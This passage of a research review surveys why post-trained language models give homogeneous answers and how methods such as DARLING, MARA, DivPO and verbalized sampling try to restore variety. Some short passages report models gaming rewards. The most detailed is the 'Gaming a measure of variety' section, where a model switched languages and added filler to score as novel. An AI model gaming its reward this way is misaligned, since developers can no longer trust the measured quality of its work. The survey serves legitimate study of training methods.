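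Counting only one expression can also make a habit seem to have gone when it hasn't. When GPT-6 Sol revised the papers it had written from 2026 abstracts, its use of "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, while its use of "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94.

The habit most clearly traced to an evaluator so far is one that OpenAI found in its own models, using records that only it holds. No company has published a comparable search of its rewards for the source of habits that several companies' models share, such as the lighthouse and "rather than".

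## Changing the evaluator or the training objective

If an evaluator's quirk makes a model repetitive, removing the quirk should restore some variety. That result would help to show that the quirk was responsible, but only if nothing else changed. Adding a reward for variety would not show this, because it might make answers more varied whatever had made them alike. The cleanest test would be to train one model with the original evaluator and another with a corrected version, then compare their answers. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins but has not published such a comparison.

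### Letting raters call a tie

One correction is to record ties instead of forcing a choice. Liu and colleagues use a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + θ·e^(−Δ))

Δ is A's score minus B's. Reversing its sign gives the chance that B wins, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties. At θ = 3, the chance of a tie is 50% when the scores are equal and 25% when they differ by 2. Training on a pair labelled as a tie pulls its two scores together.

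If raters with no preference choose at random, letting them record a tie would mainly remove the chance imbalances of a small dataset. The benefit could be larger if they tend to choose the familiar answer, because people who chose the river without preferring it could record a tie instead. Recording ties would not help with raters who slightly prefer the river.

Few public datasets include ties, so Liu and colleagues had two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, look for equally good answers in Anthropic's public comparisons. Llama found 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs, and Qwen found 3,553. They then trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, with ordinary DPO and with a version that uses the tie formula. One language model labelled the ties and the other judged the results. The tie-aware version won more often as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose, and it won clearly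 more than half the time when all the pairs were ties. These win rates measure the quality of the answers, and the study did not measure their variety.

Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for existing datasets that lack ties, where forced choices make real differences in quality look smaller. Pythia trained with this correction gave better answers than Pythia trained with ordinary DPO in 54% to 56% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. But the correction would also widen gaps that come from raters' quirks. If raters' taste for the familiar gives the river a lead of 0.41, the correction at θ = 3 would widen it to about 0.54. At β = 0.1, training would then multiply the river's odds by more than 200 instead of 58.

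### Teaching a reward model to disregard a feature

Another approach targets a known bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds invented examples that contradict the bias. To reduce a preference for jargon, they took Skywork comparisons in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the losing answer. They kept the original winner as the preferred answer in each new pair. They then mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data realistic and trained the reward models further on the combined data.

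Across the five features, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The correction hardly changed scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models' accuracy.

The averages include two biases that got worse. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that these reward models had not been too fond of lists or flattery before the training, so it overcorrected.

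The method is likely to overcorrect because the feature appears in the losing answer of every added pair. This trains the reward model to penalize the feature when it should have no effect on the score. For an arbitrary preference, it might be better to add pairs containing the same answer with and without the feature, labelled as ties.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected reward models, so their results do not show whether training with a less biased evaluator makes a model's answers more varied.

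### Keeping small score gaps small

The closest available test keeps the same evaluator but changes how training uses its scores. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO and the Athene reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 WildChat requests. They measured variety with NoveltyBench, which groups a model's answers to a prompt by meaning and counts the groups. After training, the average fell from 5.28 to 2.08 distinct answers per prompt.

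The open pipelines leave out this kind of training, which removed more than half of the model's variety. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 started with less variety and fell from 2.95 to 2.31. GX-Chen and colleagues found almost no drop when they trained a small Qwen model on similar requests. The two studies used different language models and reward models, and either could explain the difference.

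GRPO samples a group of answers to each request and calculates each answer's advantage as

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the score gaps. Suppose a group contains the river metaphor and three others, and the river scores 0.2 higher than each of them. Its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is −0.58. If the river led by 2 points, the advantages would be the same, so a trivial preference gets as much weight as a large difference in quality.

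When Li and colleagues removed the division, the number of distinct answers rose from 2.08 to 2.28, and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. This supports the idea that training magnifies meaningless score gaps. But removing the division recovered only 0.2 of the 3.2 answers lost, so most of the loss must have another source, possibly larger score gaps or common answers appearing more often in training. The change also alters how much each request counts in training, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of magnifying score gaps.

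### Aiming at a more varied target

Other methods keep the evaluator's scores but change how training uses them. Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability widely. Training then maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y), which is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to e^r(y). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model's odds of giving one answer rather than another equal the evaluator's odds of preferring it. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the model gives that answer 51% of the time.

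In the earlier example, the reward model scored the river metaphor 0.2 above three equally likely metaphors, and ordinary training at β = 0.1 produced the river in 71% of answers. Preference matching would produce it in 29%, which still reflects the reward model's quirk but doesn't amplify it.

The formula also implies that the model will sometimes give worse answers. An answer that scores 3 points below the best one appears about a twentieth as often, so twenty such answers would together appear as often as the best. Nonsense would appear too, so Xiao and colleagues restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. In their experiments, the method brought the language model's probabilities closer to the reward model's preferences, though still far from matching them. The divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

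GX-Chen and colleagues instead treat every answer above a quality threshold as equally desirable. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), has four steps:

1. The model writes a batch of answers and the evaluator scores them.
2. Answers that score above the threshold count as good.
3. The good answer with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor.
4. Each good answer y receives a new score, r(anchor) + β log( π_ref(anchor) / π_ref(y) ). Other answers keep their old scores.

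The extra term is larger for answers the reference model rarely gives, by exactly enough to offset their rarity. Suppose β is 0.1, the threshold is 0.7, and the model has three good metaphors for time and one bad one.

| Metaphor | Share in reference model | Original score | Share after ordinary training | MARA score | Share after MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 60% | 1.0 | 87% | 1.00 | 33% |
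| Pickpocket | 20% | 0.9 | 11% | 1.11 | 33% |
| Weaver | 10% | 0.8 | 2% | 1.18 | 33% |
| Sandwich | 10% | 0 | under 0.01% | 0 | under 0.01% |

These shares are the theoretical optimum, which real training may not reach. Small changes to the scores are enough to even out the probabilities of the good answers without making the sandwich likely again. They also override the evaluator's preference for the river over the weaver, whether or not that preference was justified. Two models trained separately in this way would choose the same metaphor 33% of the time, compared with 77% after ordinary training.

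The method's effect depends heavily on the threshold. Reward-model scores have no natural "good enough" level, so for open-ended requests GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's scores. If the evaluator is arbitrarily biased against weavers, responses featuring them could fall below the threshold and get no help from the method.

The method also balances individual texts instead of ideas. If the river appears in a thousand good wordings and the weaver in ten, giving every wording the same probability would make the river a hundred times as likely as the weaver. Longer answers have lower probabilities, so they could receive a bonus for their length alone. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety with no loss in quality on tasks with and without checkable answers.

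Inverse probability scaling, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, addresses the extra training that common answers get because they are sampled more often. It divides each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the sampled group. If the river appears six times in ten and scores 1.0, each copy gets a reward of 1.0/0.6, or about 1.7. If the weaver appears once and scores 0.8, it gets 0.8/0.1, or 8. The process settles when each answer's share is proportional to its original score. For the scores in the table, the shares are 37% river, 33% pickpocket, 30% weaver and 0% sandwich.

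In the grid game where ordinary GRPO favoured one of four equally rewarded regions, the scaled version covered all four. Its distance from the ideal distribution was 0.003, against 0.028 for GRPO. Sinha and colleagues also report that on reasoning tasks with several valid answers, the scaled version collapsed less and performed at least as well.

Applying this method to an ordinary reward model would be harder. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing under the Bradley–Terry formula, but with this method it would raise the sandwich's share from zero to 23%. The method therefore needs rewards with a meaningful zero, such as those from a mechanical check. It also needs a way to decide when two answers count as the same, which is easy for the final answer to a sum but hard for a short story.

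In RLVR, some researchers have loosened or replaced the KL penalty, which otherwise keeps a model close to the solutions its reference model is most likely to give. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that researchers have neglected the choice of penalty as a way to keep models from losing variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds a target distribution from each group of sampled solutions and trains the model to match the whole distribution. *SAGE* (2026) warns that a weaker penalty can widen the range of solutions but often makes training unstable, so that the model exploits flaws in the reward or gives fewer correct answers on the first try.

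### Rewarding variety directly

Developers can also make variety part of the score. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which pairs of answers a model learns from. The model writes many answers to a request, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would train on the best and worst answers. DivPO instead trains the model to prefer the most unusual high-scoring answer over the most typical low-scoring one. The researchers judged how unusual an answer was by its probability, by how common its words were, or by asking a language model.

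In one test, they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before further training, it named more than 10% of these people Astrid. When both methods kept learning from new answers, DivPO produced up to 45.6% more variety in these details than DPO, with higher quality scores. On a story-writing task, variety rose by 74.6% with similar win rates.

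In the task of inventing people, the reward was 1 for any correctly formatted answer and 0 for anything else, so Astrid earned the same reward as any other name. DPO still reduced variety, which means that at least some of the loss on this task did not come from a quirk of the evaluator.

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, rewards variety during reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to a request, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. DARLING then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. In the paper's example, two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three jokes, so its score is multiplied by 2/3, while the other two jokes keep their full scores.

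The table compares this with other ways of training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o judged the win rates, which adjust for length.

| Training | Distinct answers per prompt | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| GRPO with a bonus for improbable answers | 3.53 | 45.6% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

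DARLING kept the original variety and improved quality more than training for quality alone. With Llama 3.3 70B, it raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26. The only sign of a drawback was on a set of hard prompts, where the 8B model's win rate was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for ordinary GRPO, though the margins of error overlap.

The variety figures probably overstate the method's benefit. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human judgements used to train NoveltyBench's classifier, so the benchmark scores the model on almost exactly what it had learned to produce. The results in competition maths are more independent. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DARLING solved 3.5 percentage points more of the problems on a single try than one trained with GRPO, and 7.6 points more with 128 tries. The gap should widen with extra tries if DARLING makes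 the model explore more approaches.

The scores can miss problems like those in one of the paper's printed examples. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says there is no need to explain. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but each time it adds an explanation the user said wasn't needed. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons, although they are the same answer to someone who wanted only the name of a shop.

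### Gaming a measure of variety

A variety reward is also an evaluator and can have its own quirks. Li and colleagues showed this by replacing their classifier with a simpler measure, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers. On ordinary requests, the model won about as often as before but gave only 3.59 distinct answers per prompt instead of 5.49, because it had learned to vary its wording more than its ideas.

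In maths, the model exploited the measure more obviously. It switched to other languages or added remarks about the problem's difficulty, because such text rarely matched the other answers. Its average accuracy on a single try was 22.5%, below the 23.4% of the model trained without a variety reward.

A classifier that compares meaning is harder to exploit, but the result still depends on which differences it counts. If it counts a new reason for the same recommendation as a new answer, the model will learn to supply new reasons. If developers all used the same public classifier, their models might also learn to vary their answers in the same ways.

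### Preserving several viewpoints

For opinions and values, the problem may start before any scoring, because the replies that raters compare rarely express traditional values or put security first. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore asked one model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one reply expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that put security first rose from 30% to 53%.

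They then tested whether training on more varied candidates makes a difference. GPT-4o chose the preferred reply in each set according to one value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained two Llama models on those choices. They did this separately for candidates sampled from one model, candidates from 21 models, and the deliberately varied candidates. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model expressed the value more than the original did.

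The fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time with the varied candidates, but only about half the time with either kind of ordinary candidate, which is what we would expect if they had learned nothing. The evaluator was the same throughout, so the lack of variety among the ordinary candidates must have kept the models from learning. This is one of the clearest causal results about viewpoints, and it suggests that a fairer evaluator would achieve little if the replies it compared were still nearly identical.

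The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree. A developer who averaged those judgments into a single reward model could still end up with one dominant viewpoint. In their experiments, the researchers also taught models one value at a time and did not test whether a model would express several.

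Fine-tuning on a representative spread of human answers requires no learned evaluator. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* trained four small assistants on answers to three large opinion surveys. It divides the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. Three of the assistants started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some models' solutions were initially more varied than people's, and the same training reduced that variety. A model with a ratio of 1 is as varied as people are, but it could still favour different answers.

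Jo fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the percentages of people who chose each answer to political survey questions. On questions left out of training, the average distance between the model's percentages and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 before fine-tuning.

Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo also trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people respond to questions such as what people read besides books. The untrained model produced none of the recorded answers on about 30% of questions, and training reduced this to 20% on new questions. But the model also lost its creative abilities on other tasks, so learning to match the variety of people's short answers evidently did not make it more varied in general.

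A model can also present several viewpoints within one answer. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train for it. They reward an answer for covering more of a list of reference viewpoints, for presenting viewpoints that are distinct from one another, and for following a set format.

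The researchers found that a simple similarity score could match several sentences to the same reference viewpoint, often because the sentences shared stock moral phrases. So they masked words repeated from the question and allowed each sentence to match only one viewpoint. On a test that checks whether an answer supports each reference viewpoint, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16.6 when the prompt didn't ask for several perspectives and 27.2 when it did. After training, the model scored 46.7 without that request in the prompt.

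This kind of pluralism could make different models more alike. A language model generated the reference viewpoints, which people then reviewed, so the reward teaches a model to reproduce one fixed list. The format also requires each viewpoint to begin with the same phrase and a summary to come after the viewpoints. If two companies adopted the method, each would give its users a wider range of opinions, but both might give the same opinions in the same layout.

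### What later training can recover

Pretraining may limit any method that learns from a model's own answers. MARA, inverse probability scaling, DivPO and DARLING can make a rare good answer more common only after the model has written it. If the model gives an answer once in 10,000 attempts and training samples eight answers at a time, that answer will appear in about one group in 1,250. Llama's base model already compared time to a river in 87% of its completions when the text began like an assistant's reply, so these methods would have few alternatives to reinforce.

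However, assistants can still produce some of the variety missing from their usual answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that models can express other values but do not do so by default, since one model produced far more varied replies when asked for them. DARLING also gave Llama 3.3 70B more variety than it had before the extra training. Neither result shows how much variety a base model could have produced.

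Even fully restoring each model's variety would not necessarily make models differ from one another. DARLING and the other variety rewards compare a model's answers only with its own other answers. If two companies' models each learned to alternate evenly between the river, the pickpocket and the weaver, either one would give a user variety, but consulting the second would add no new ideas. Reducing that overlap would require a reward for differing from other companies' models, which none of these methods includes.

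## Getting variety back without retraining

An assistant that nearly always compares time to a river may still be able to produce other metaphors. If so, users and developers could get them by changing a prompt or a setting, which costs far less than retraining the model. This would also suggest that post-training mainly changed the model's default answers, not the range of answers it can give.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

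The best-known method is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in the paper where they estimated typicality bias. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, with a probability for each. The user can also ask for only unlikely answers, such as those with probabilities below 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues argue that post-training makes a model give the most typical reply to any request, so users can get variety by making requests whose typical reply is varied. A request for one joke typically gets a stock joke, but they expect a request for a set of jokes with probabilities to get a set that resembles the range in the pretraining data. They tested this with the names of US states. Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each name appears in a public pretraining dataset. Direct requests for a state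 repeatedly produced California and Texas.

Poems, stories and jokes produced with verbalized sampling were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests, as measured with embeddings. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A plain list | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
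| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list, without stated probabilities, produced nearly all of the gain in variety for jokes but hardly helped for stories. A model that writes several jokes in one reply can avoid repeating the earlier ones.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the probabilities added little. It compared lists with and without them on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the right answers without probabilities and 87.2% with them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% without them and 93.8% with them.

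The best evidence that variety survives post-training comes from Zhang and colleagues, who scored the variety of Tülu 3 70B's poems at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4%. When asked for one poem at a time, the model scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, which asks for several poems in a list, the score stayed at around 30% throughout, about two-thirds of the base model's. DPO therefore roughly halved the variety of the model's default poems but hardly reduced the variety it could produce in a list.

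An AI judge gave lower quality scores to answers from both kinds of list, although larger models lost less quality and gained more variety. The extra variety was still useful in training data. Two models each wrote 1,000 competition maths problems, and the researchers trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests before this training, 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

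### The argument over min-p

Developers can also change how a model picks each word. Jiang and colleagues tried one such method, min-p, which discards possible next words that are much less likely than the most likely one. Most pairs of answers from the same model still scored above 0.8 in similarity. In an earlier version of their paper, they concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level".

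Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other methods or about prompts, and that the Hivemind paper didn't test any change to training. They also doubt that min-p increases variety, because some of them had earlier reanalyzed human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found that it had no advantage over ordinary sampling.

Jiang and colleagues take a more moderate position in the current version of the Hivemind paper. They call methods that leave the model unchanged "an important part of the solution" and training "another crucial component". Their remaining argument is that users should not have to find and configure the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a company can add instructions to its own product, so users need not do anything. They also complain that the paper offers no evidence for training remedies,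 but this matters less now that other groups have shown, with methods such as DARLING, that training can increase variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording a prompt increases variety. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using the plain request and five rewordings. One rewording asked for a "creative" metaphor. Another cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés, and a third told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something different. All five rewordings increased variety on most of the embedding measures. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%.

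However, the share of answers that the language model could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not assess whether the new metaphors were any good.

The rewordings also reduced repetition within each model more than they reduced similarity between models. The researchers estimated how many independent directions the answers' embeddings varied in. The poet prompt raised this number by 66% within each model, but by only 26% across the models' average answers. On a simpler measure, the average distance between embeddings, the rewordings did not move the models' average answers further apart.

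### Requests for something unusual

When asked for something original, different models may still give the same answer. Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit. They named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when he asked for any fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

Banning the usual answers can also create new favourites. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of overused character names to avoid in stories. The models began repeating other names, and the share of their names that appear in civil registers fell by more than half.

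A method based on verbalized sampling worked much better. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. A separate program chooses one set, favouring names that were rare in that model's earlier stories. The strictest version cut the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of the improvement remained even when the program did not track earlier names. Tracking them still helps, because the model otherwise has no record of what it wrote for other requests.

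### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model may be able to identify the acceptable answers and still be unable to choose among them at random. In an example from *SimpleStrat*, a model playing rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to state the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

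The researchers measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the intended and actual probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible error. Over five such tasks, the average error was between 0.43 and 0.52 with eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time, and 0.03 with two prompts that asked for the whole distribution. The researchers had specified the target probabilities, so stating the whole distribution may have required little more than repeating them.

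A test with 100 US opinion survey questions was harder. In the usual method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different imaginary people, and the researchers added up the answers. The average error against the real survey was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when they instead asked GPT-4o once per question to estimate the percentage of the public that chose each answer. When they repeated a question 50 times for the same imaginary person, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases.

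Raising the temperature cannot fix this. A model computes probabilities from scores called logits, and if the top two answers' logits differ by g, the odds between them at temperature T are

e^(g/T)

In some of the tasks, g was about 14, which makes the odds about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1 and still about 1,100 to one at 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17, which would turn ordinary text into nonsense.

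Step-by-step instructions for making a random choice did not help much either, because the model still had to pick a random number itself. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

A developer can restore variety by having the model list options with probabilities and an ordinary program pick one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model lists the river at 40%, the pickpocket at 30%, the weaver at 20% and the candle at 10%. An app that always displays the first item will show the river every time, while an app that draws from the list will eventually show all four. Two companies that drew independently from this list would show the same metaphor only 30% of the time, so random selection can reduce convergence even when their models give identical distributions.

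Models get worse at sampling during post-training, and this can happen without an evaluator. In OLMo 2, the average error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Mistral's 7B assistant also sampled much less accurately than its base model, and Mistral describes its post-training as SFT without RLHF.

### Output formats and reasoning settings

Some settings make answers more alike without any change to the model. They are therefore rival explanations for similarity between the assistants people use.

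The format of the reply can affect how varied the answers are. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated 31 of the census's one-word requests and added only an instruction to reply in JSON, a format that software can easily read. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, meaning the models' answers became more conventional. For "Pick a word", the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so the instruction mostly made existing favourites more common.

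XML, another data format, had a similar effect. YAML and CSV had no clear effect overall, and asking for answers in square brackets made them slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that JSON and XML have this effect partly because models are trained to use software tools, and often reply to tools in those formats. Forcing the model to produce valid JSON had little more effect than asking for it.

The effect also differed between models. DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell by half, from 2.63 to 1.32 bits, while the most conventional models barely changed. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. A company that uses a model inside its software may therefore get different answers from those people see in chat, and usually a narrower range.

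Even the chat format may reduce variety. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers separating the user's messages from the assistant's made answers more alike, even at high temperatures. This fits the finding that base models give a narrower range of metaphors when the text begins like an assistant's reply.

Reasoning is another setting that companies often leave on by default. In the larger census, 22 of the 25 models that could answer with or without reasoning gave more conventional answers with their usual settings than with reasoning off. On average, an answer given with the usual settings was about 1.5 times as common among other models' answers as one given with reasoning off. The effect may not extend to longer texts, since Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that reasoning did not change how much models repeated character names.

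Users can't always control these settings. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, 47 of the 105 models varied their answers as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Researchers who compare such models are measuring the combined effects of training and serving settings.

### When sameness is wanted

Adding variety to every answer would make some answers wrong. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts requests into eight types, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country has one right answer, so no variety is desirable. If the request is to name any Spanish-speaking country, many answers are correct. For a maths problem, the method can vary but the result should not.

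Researchers generated five answers to each of 344 requests. When given general instructions to be diverse, models gave about two different answers on average to factual questions with one right answer, so at least one had to be wrong. The researchers then had the models identify the type of request first and follow instructions written for that type. With this method, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently gave a single answer to each factual question. It also increased variety in creative writing and advice more than the general instructions did.

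For a factual question, a developer should preserve agreement on the answer and allow variety only in the explanation. It is not worrying if two models both name Mexico as the most populous Spanish-speaking country.

More variety is appropriate when a user asks for advice, because different suggestions or viewpoints may be equally reasonable. Picking one at random would be arbitrary, as it would be for contested political questions, so a developer could have the model give several options in one answer and let the user choose. The facts behind the options should stay the same.

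When people ask for a poem, variety between answers matters most. One poem cannot show the full range of subjects, forms and points of view, so if a model writes the same kind of poem for everyone, no one sees that range. Changing only the vocabulary would not help much. Jain and colleagues count two pieces of creative writing as different when they differ in elements such as theme, tone or structure.

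Whether variety seems to reduce quality can depend on the evaluator. When Jain and colleagues scored GPT-4o's answers with a reward model and measured variety by vocabulary, more varied answers had clearly lower scores. When they used AI judges with a checklist for each request, and measured variety by the differences that matter for the task, the loss of quality was negligible. They changed the measures of quality and variety at the same time, so the comparison does not show that the reward model penalised variety for its own sake.

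This approach depends on recognising the type of request. Commercial models identified it correctly about 85% of the time, but the smaller open models did so only about 50% of the time. Developers could also build the distinction between types of request into training. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced DARLING's measure of variety with judges that took the type of request into account. The trained model gave more varied answers where variety was useful, and the new measure could also discourage variety where a question had one right answer.
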